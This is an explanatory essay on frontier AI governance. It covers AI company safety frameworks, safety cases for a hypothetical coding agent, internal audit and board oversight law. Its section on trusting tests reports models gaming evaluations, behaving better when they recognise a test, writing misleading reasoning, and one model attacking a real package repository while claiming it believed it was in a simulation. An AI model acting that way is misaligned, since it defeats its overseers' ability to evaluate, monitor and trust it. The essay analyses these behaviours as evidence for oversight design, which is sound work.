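OpenAI also makes its commitments depend on competitors, but in a different way. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels of capability. At "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model, and at "Critical" it also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

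OpenAI must therefore hold back unless it can justify an exception, whereas Anthropic must delay only if certain facts about its rivals are clear. When nobody knows much about what the rivals are doing, which is most of the time, OpenAI's version is stricter on paper. Outsiders can't tell from the text whether OpenAI would really stop at "Critical".

California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but that framework may not be the document people quote. In December 2025, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its better-known policy, and it deals with California's legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

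### Did Anthropic break a promise?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe the rewrite broke a commitment, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless.

The commentary's main complaint is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It is fair to say that the pledges were weakened, but not that this was done quietly, at least for version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced and explained in a public post.

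Others doubt that there was a firm promise to break. The post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written while OpenAI's framework was still a beta, argued that Anthropic's policy didn't strictly require a pause, and that the company had misled people by presenting it as if it did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the rewrite of that policy. Its author had hoped from the start that such policies would spread good practices, build agreement about the risks and give governments a minimum to write into law, and thought they could do this without being ironclad.

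Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued about an earlier description of if-then commitments, which included the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". One commenter thought it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for when other companies weren't delaying. But that description also discussed escape clauses, and relied more on government action than on companies stopping by themselves.

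Anthropic seems to have withdrawn a promise rather than broken one, because it changed its rule before the rule required it to stop. That is still a serious criticism, since advance commitments are meant to bind a company when they become hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew this one two weeks after reporting that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and crossing that threshold would have required a written case about misalignment, not an automatic halt. But anyone relying on the old policy had reason to feel let down.

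The collective action argument has some merit, because holding back the coding agent does little to protect the hospital if rivals release equally capable agents with poor filters. But this supports an exception that applies once rivals have done so, like OpenAI's, rather than removing the general rule in advance. An exception is also risky because each company can point to the others, and they can all lower their standards together. Requiring a company to announce that it is using the exception and publish its evidence would at least make this visible.

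Anthropic also argues that detailed rules go out of date. This is a stronger reason to let a developer change its tests than to let it change what follows from the results. A developer needs to be able to replace a hacking test once models get nearly everything on it right, but it doesn't need to be able to decide whether a score matters after seeing it. Most of the changes in 2024 were to tests, and the central change in 2026 was to the consequences of results.

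### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. A safety framework is supposed to lead to decisions like these, which raises the question of whether Anthropic's framework did.

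It arguably did. Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold is met when the rate of AI progress roughly doubles, plausibly because of automation. This is demanding, as Anthropic's example shows. If the computing power used in training normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, progress is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold progress (9 × 9).

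Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, and didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR had access to extensive internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of METR's reasoning.

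Meeting the threshold didn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. The first situation in the appendix requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said in an essay that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have their risks under control, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in the same essay for a law to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up. The policy also notes that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, which a company can do without a policy.

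Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time, so the delay was discretionary. The framework may still have influenced it, since Anthropic recommends better security and alignment for any developer that reaches this threshold. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic would have had to delay if it judged its safeguards inadequate for the next model, although it would still have made that judgement itself.

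A voluntary delay protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but the company can decide when to end it. Amodei said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). That leaves the standard for restarting up to Anthropic. The company does plan to write a policy on the pace of development, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) gives the deadline as mid-January, the month training is due to begin.

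## How do documentation and safety cases show that a model is safe enough?

A company that has promised to hold back the coding agent until its safeguards are good enough has to show that they are. The executives and board members who decide on the release won't run the tests, and neither will most outsiders, so they depend on documents that the company's own staff write.

### What the records contain

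The most basic record is the *test log*. It should give the model's version and tools, how much computing power it could use, how many attempts it made and what it did in each. A published score usually leaves most of this out, which can make the score impossible to interpret. In mid-2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, showed that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent can use changes its measured ability. If the coding agent fails to break into the practice network, a reader needs to know whether it lacked the skill or reached that limit.

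Logs also let a company discover later what it missed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 document, points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation. The company noticed only when it reviewed its past tests. Its records are still incomplete, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for central records of all its critical development work.

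A *decision record* should set out who approved a release, what evidence they had, and who disagreed. Outsiders rarely see one. They are more likely to see a *system card*, which a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's training and testing. The card for Mythos Preview, for example, covers the training data, outside testing, and Anthropic's decision not to make the model generally available.

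Readers of system cards have to check which system a score belongs to. Anthropic released one 2026 model in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. This is because Fable 5's filters detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score is therefore a fair guide to what customers can do with it, but not to what a thief could do with the stolen weights.

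A *risk report* covers a company's models as of a given date and adds a judgement of the overall risk. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, its evidence and its safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must acknowledge each redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. But the reports don't accompany releases, so customers could have the coding agent for months before one appeared, unless the agent was so much more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had to produce a separate analysis.

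The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and components. The average fell partly because the researchers made several criteria harder to meet. But companies also cooperated less, with 30 percent of those contacted agreeing to submit their own reports, compared with 74 percent the year before.

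According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the source of the scores, companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release. The lack of usage data matters most for the coding agent, because nobody can estimate the number of attacks without that data. A high score wouldn't make the agent safe, because the index measures only how much a company discloses. We can't infer from IBM's score of 95 whether its models are dangerous.

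### A safety case for the coding agent

A safety case explains why the developer thinks the agent is safe enough, which the logs and system cards may not do. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and the practice has since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer writes a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence. The arguments explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A *defeater* is a reason why part of the case might fail.

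The top claim in the coding agent's safety case is that the yearly chance of major harm will stay below 1 in 10,000 if the agent is released. The developer has to define every part of this claim. Major harm means something like a hospital losing its emergency department for a week. The agent includes the model, its filters and its tools. The customers are businesses that have passed an identity check. The safety case expires after six months, or sooner if the agent gets a new tool.

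In 2024, UK AISI thought capability tests were enough to show that models were safe with respect to certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, because existing models couldn't cause them. Two models have since broken into an entire practice network, so a developer can no longer rely on that argument alone for hacking. The safety case for the coding agent therefore combines three claims.

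| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| *Inability*: the agent's help is decisive in no more than 1% of serious attempts | Repeated runs on the practice network; expert estimates of what the score means for real targets | The testers gave it too little time; the model held back |
| *Safeguards*: filters and account checks miss no more than 1% of those attacks | Simulated attacks by staff and outsiders | Real attackers use other methods; the filters are off for some customers |
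| *Monitoring*: staff stop 95% of the attacks that get through before they can do major harm | Fake attacks planted among real customers' requests | Staff review only a sample; the agent's written reasoning doesn't reveal the attack |

As before, the developer expects 100 serious attempts a year and assumes that a tenth of the attacks nobody stops cause major harm.

100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00005

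The result is 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit. A real developer would want a much larger margin, but these numbers are enough to illustrate the argument.

The multiplication assumes that attacks which get past the filters are no harder for staff to spot than other attacks. They probably are harder, since a clever disguise may fool both the filters and the staff. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend listing simplifications like this one and arguing that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand, a test the independence assumption might not pass.

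### When the model knows it is being tested

Suppose a reviewer suggests that the agent recognised the practice network as a test and deliberately did badly. The low score is then no longer good evidence of the agent's skill, so it gives less support to the inability claim, though the objection doesn't show that the agent is dangerous.

A short calculation shows how much damage this does. Before testing, the developer thinks it equally likely that the agent is weak, and decisive in 1 percent of attempts, or strong, and decisive in 10 percent. A weak agent scores below the limit 95 percent of the time. A strong one that tries its best does so only 5 percent of the time. If the agent then scores below the limit, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it is weak:

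0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95

Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a strong agent would notice the test and fail on purpose. A strong agent would then score below the limit 52.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05), and the same low score supports much less confidence:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.525) = 0.64

The yearly risk is 1 in 20,000 if the agent is weak and 1 in 2,000 if it is strong. Averaging the two, weighted by the developer's confidence in each case, gives about 1 in 14,000 without the defeater and about 1 in 4,800 with it. The defeater therefore makes the top claim fail, even though nobody has seen the agent do anything wrong.

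The developer could try to answer the defeater with more realistic tests, or by training a copy of the model specifically to do well at hacking. It could also sell the agent only to a small group of closely vetted customers. If this cut the expected attempts from 100 a year to 10, the risk would be 1 in 20,000 even for a strong agent, and the case would hold without the inability claim. Barrett and colleagues worked through a similar process for a fictional robotics company that wanted a coding agent to write its product code. Looking for weaknesses in the safety case led them to change the system and the decision as well as the document.

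### Can anyone still trust the tests?

The 50 percent figure is hypothetical, but Anthropic has shown experimentally that a model can behave differently when tested. As thezvi recounts, its researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. When they described a set of impossible programming tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often wrote that not cheating was the behaviour being tested for. Before this training, the description made no significant difference. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to seek high scores this way, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary models behave differently when tested. It does show that a model can pass a test of its conduct because it recognises the test.

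In that experiment, the model revealed what it was doing in its *visible reasoning*, the steps a model writes out before it answers or acts. A developer could rely on this reasoning to catch an agent that deliberately underperforms in tests or helps with a break-in. Two kinds of evidence from 2026 make relying on it look less safe.

If a model's reward depends on what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic tries to exclude the reasoning when it calculates rewards, but has repeatedly failed to do so. In the August Risk Report, it estimated that this had affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites an earlier figure of about 8 percent for Mythos Preview and notes that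 the error had gone unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

The other comes from how models have behaved. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers use. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model thought no one could get hurt.

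IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes tests in which UK AISI gave models a transcript of sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors, mostly covertly, but did not start any on its own.

Anthropic's tests, however, suggest that current models are bad at complicated reasoning they don't write down, and bad at leaving incriminating thoughts out of what they do write. thezvi, who disputes much of the Risk Report, thinks models probably can't do much in secret for now. But this evidence also comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding things might hide that ability during testing.

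Monitoring is also limited by how little staff can read. Anthropic's system for monitoring its employees' use of AI passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. A second round of automated filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two kinds of test it also discarded most of the real problems. The developer would need much better evidence than this to support its 95 percent claim for monitoring.

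Tests are still good at showing that a model is dangerous. An agent can't fake breaking into a practice network, so a high score is sound evidence for adding safeguards, while a low score is much weaker evidence for leaving them out. Similarly, a plan to attack a hospital in an agent's written reasoning is a good reason to stop the agent, but harmless-looking reasoning is a poor reason to let it continue. A safety case for a capable model should therefore depend mainly on the model's safeguards and on limits to who can use it.

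### The closest real documents

Google DeepMind has published what looks very much like a safety case, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

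*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after working about a day a week for three months. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit, but it didn't define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used it to make deployment decisions or whether it was only a research exercise.

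Their best objection was to the claim about stealth, which DeepMind had supported by arguing that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were honest mistakes, so a misaligned model with the same access may not need to be especially stealthy to do as much damage.

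UK AISI has concentrated on methods. With the Centre for the Governance of AI, it wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which shows how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. A developer could use it for the coding agent's inability claim. AISI presents it as a template for part of a safety case, so it isn't a judgement on any real product. Feakins and colleagues also criticise it for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

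Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the most substantial of these documents, at 186 pages. Its analysis of misalignment contains eight numbered claims. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards. Much of this analysis depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Anthropic acknowledges, as a safety case should, that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

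The report meets the definition in that it has claims, arguments, evidence and at least one explicit defeater. It falls short mainly because its top claim is only that the risk is "low". It does give numerical estimates for the development and use of new biological weapons, which thezvi reports as ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. The report also covers several models rather than a single release, and it leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats, so it would not cover the hospital break-in.

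### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for about thirty years. They treated the case as paperwork, left many hazards unresolved, and missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot-air pipe. The outside firm hired as independent adviser endorsed the work without properly checking it.

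The main criticism of safety cases is that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and will usually find some. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only give official approval to a decision already made. An AI developer is at least as exposed to this problem as the Nimrod's engineers were, because the people writing its safety case work for a company that wants to launch the model.

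AI companies also use a version of the thirty-years argument. The first claim in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is about what to expect based on experience with earlier models. That experience is evidence, but it becomes weaker each time a new model can do things the old ones couldn't. thezvi finds the same weakness in the August report, which addresses misalignment that appears only in particular situations mostly by arguing that "our experience suggests this".

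Another of thezvi's objections is to Anthropic's argument that it was enough to examine eight routes to catastrophe. Anthropic had prepared defences for those eight, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would do against a danger it hadn't thought of. The developer's staff could likewise write an excellent case against every attack they had imagined and still miss one they hadn't.

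Some critics would abandon safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence, from the first design decisions until the system is retired, but that AI companies have mostly written theirs at the end of development. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe partly because it survived its tests and partly because they can point to the design choices that made failure unlikely. This is a good reply, but it is difficult to apply to the coding agent. The developer can document which training data it chose, but can't explain how those choices produced the agent's behaviour in the way an engineer can explain a turbine blade.

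### Making the authors look for faults

One remedy is to have someone else look for flaws in the safety case. This can work, as when METR found that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft also had an independent adviser, who failed to catch its flaws. An independent reviewer only helps if they have enough time, access to the documents and a reason to care about the answer.

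Authors can also write down the defeaters themselves and leave the unanswered ones visible. The reviewers of DeepMind's case went further and wrote *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the system is not safe. Feakins and colleagues are wary of a related method, the "risk case", because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. However, risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, while a counter-case only has to accompany one. A counter-case for the coding agent would take little work to produce, and it would give the head of product's opponents a structured argument instead of a general feeling of unease.

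Barrett and colleagues worry that staff under time pressure can now have an AI system draft a safety case that reads well but that nobody at the company understands. They would require the person who approves a release to explain the argument, predict how the system will behave in new circumstances, say what would change their mind, and list what they don't understand. They have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

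Finally, a company can revise its safety case after release. Anthropic does this more openly than most. In August it raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", a change it attributes to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure from the same report. For eleven months, filters against biological weapons had not been running on the contractors' conversations, which carried a label meant for internal use. Even if those filters had excellent test results, a safety case claiming that they protected every user would have been wrong throughout that period.

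Revising a safety case is more convincing if the developer says beforehand what would make it withdraw the case. The coding agent's developer can do this easily. If the three claims are correct, an attack in which the agent's help is decisive should get past both the filters and the monitoring about once in 2,000 years (100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year). A single confirmed example in the first six months would mean the case was almost certainly wrong, even if the hospital's emergency department stayed open.

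## Who inside the company can say no?

The coding agent's safety case goes to the people who decide on the release. If it shows a risk above the limit, at least one of them has to be able to stop the launch, and that person shouldn't be the one who gains most from going ahead. Banks and manufacturers have faced the same problem for decades, and many divide the work the same way.

### The three lines

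The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body for people who audit their own employers, calls this division the Three Lines Model.

- The *first line* is everyone who makes and sells the product. They own its risks and manage them from day to day.
- The *second line* consists of specialists in risk, security and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge its judgements.
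- The *third line* is internal audit. It is independent of management, checks whether the other controls work, and reports to the board.

The IIA's 2020 text makes the board "ultimately accountable for governance". The board also sets up the internal audit function and approves its charter (IIA, 2025). This matters because auditors will hesitate to criticise a chief executive who can cut their budget or dismiss them. The IIA revised the model in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision kept the structure and added guidance on accountability, independence and coordination.

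The Chartered IIA's *Explained* notes that smaller organisations may blend the first two lines, while financial regulators require banks to keep them apart. An AI developer has a reason to blend them, because the people who can get the best hacking performance out of a model are often the people who built it, but those people also want it released.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies and argued that it could expose risks nobody is responsible for and help the board oversee management. The first failure in the coding agent's case was that nobody thought of burglars. A specialist whose job is to look for what the product team has missed makes such an oversight less likely.

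### The nine days before launch

The developer's framework requires the chief executive and a safety officer to decide together. With the three lines in place, the powers over the release might look like this:

| Person | Task | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product (first line) | Owns the risk; makes sure the tests and safeguards are ready | Can postpone it, but can't approve it alone |
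| Head of risk (second line) | Challenges the tests and the safety case | Can object, and take the objection to the chief executive and the board |
| Chief executive and safety officer | Decide on the release | Either can stop it |
| Head of internal audit (third line) | Checks whether staff followed the company's own rules | Can't stop it, but can go to the board without the chief executive's permission |
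| Board | Oversees all of them | Can overrule or replace the chief executive |

When the agent scores above the limit, the head of product may be right that the test is unrealistic, but under this arrangement has to persuade the head of risk, whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. If the head of risk disagrees, the chief executive and the safety officer see both arguments in writing, and the board can read them later.

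A safety officer's veto provides little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the officer at will. Banks face the same problem, and international banking standards say that the board should approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer. An AI developer could adopt this rule without new research.

### What internal audit can catch

Internal audit is too slow to settle a dispute in nine days. It is useful months earlier, when auditors can check whether testers have enough time and whether bad results reach the board unedited. Auditors don't need more technical skill than the testers to find that someone rewrote a summary.

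*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for such a function partly because dangerous abilities can appear unnoticed and developers don't seem to follow best practice in managing risk. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Internal auditors might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filtering of its contractors' conversations. A test of the filters alone could have missed it, but an auditor who traced a sample of conversations through the system would have had a good chance of finding it.

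Companies still have to work out how to set up internal audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines the scope and frequency of audits, access to technical information, and whether to use employees or hire outsiders. Employees can get access to secret material more easily, but outsiders are less dependent on the company. Anthropic's current policy commits the company to a regular "internal review" of how it implements the policy, but doesn't specify who carries out the review or whether they report to the board, so it could be a real audit or a meeting among the people responsible.

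Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individual auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. Banking gives good reason to take the second warning seriously. Many British banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the system had created a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI developer could make the same mistake by appointing a junior employee as head of risk.

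### What Delaware law asks of the board

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe them. The central case on oversight is *Caremark* (1996), a suit in the state's Court of Chancery against the directors of a health-care company. As the law firm Akin summarises it, directors may be liable if they fail to set up or monitor systems to keep the company within the law and inform themselves of risks. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court made clear that shareholders must show bad faith. They usually do this by showing that the directors never made a good-faith effort to create a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports.

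*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the duty more force. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although ice cream was all the company made. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' suit to proceed. Pierluigi Matera (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that courts now examine oversight more closely when a risk is critical to the company's business. Severe misuse of a model would seem to be such a risk for a frontier developer.

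The Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no real system for overseeing aircraft safety, so the court let their claim go ahead. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Such victories are rare. The judge who decided *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", as quoted in *Duty of Oversight* (2026), which discusses the next Boeing case. After the crashes, Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee, among other reforms. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing jet in mid-air. Shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) explains that directors must make a good-faith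 effort but need not be infallible. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) adds that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after headline-grabbing events.

Some claims do survive. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court allowed one over sexual misconduct to proceed. In July 2025 Meta's shareholders took an $8 billion claim to trial, and the parties settled on the second day. It may have been the first such claim against a director of a public company to reach trial, according to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

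*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May 2026 that no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim over a failure to oversee AI risk. In a fairly similar earlier suit, a shareholder accused a telecommunications company of failing to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI. The court dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to act first would be futile (Law360, 2024).

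In the coding agent's case, the duty gives directors a strong reason to have a safety committee, receive regular reports and keep minutes, but much less reason to say no to a release. A board that sees the high score, discusses it for an hour and approves the release has probably done enough to avoid liability, even if the decision was terrible. A board that never asked for the score is at greater risk of liability. The *McDonald's* case extended the duty to officers within their own areas, so a safety officer who hides the score could be liable too.

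None of this helps the hospital directly, because shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf and any money usually goes to the company. Matera raises the newer problem that companies increasingly use AI for compliance monitoring and similar work. If the developer's own model summarises the test results for the board, the directors are relying for their information on the technology they are supposed to oversee.

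### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Ordinary boards answer to shareholders, who may want the coding agent released. Anthropic has tried to change who chooses its board by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single special share and uses it to elect a majority of the directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, and Anthropic designed it to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

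The documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed in October 2026, set out the limits of this power. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders also use it to elect every director the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

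*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can't order the company to hold back a model, but they can advise it and replace directors, who can then instruct or replace the chief executive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four current trustees are a health charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None of them built a career in AI safety, which was one of the fields Anthropic listed when it described the trust in 2023.

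Even the majority on the board can be weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. Until the fourth was filled, the other three directors could outvote the trust's three, because one of them was Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check how the trust could be changed or dissolved.

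Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust more specific powers. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, public or private, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trust also has something close to a veto if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models, because both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether that argument played a "major role".

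For an ordinary risk report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the trust. Anthropic sends the report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to those two bodies and asks for comments within 30 days. A review that starts nine days before launch would probably finish after customers had the agent. Because these powers come from the policy, the board can remove them after consulting the trust.

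### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt new AI systems that it finds dangerous, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though Fortune (2025) reports that he can observe all the company's board meetings.

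The committee has its current position because of two state attorneys general. OpenAI needed their agreement to restructure in October 2025 because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets, and they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security issues. The memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) states that they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests in those decisions. Directors of an ordinary company would risk a lawsuit if they ignored those interests.

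This removes one bad reason for releasing the coding agent but leaves many others. A director could sincerely argue that humanity benefits from better software, or that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Anthropic has the same weakness, since it must balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that people in Silicon Valley may really believe their work is for the good of humanity. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

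The two bodies have quite different powers:

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Separate from the company, with one special share | Part of the controlling nonprofit's board |
| Power over one release | No direct power to stop it | Can halt it |
| Power over directors | Elects a majority | None of its own; the nonprofit's board appoints and removes them |
| Protection from financial pressure | Trustees have no financial stake | Safety decisions must ignore shareholders' interests |
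| Outside enforcement | No restructuring agreement with a state | Attorneys general monitor the company and can sue |

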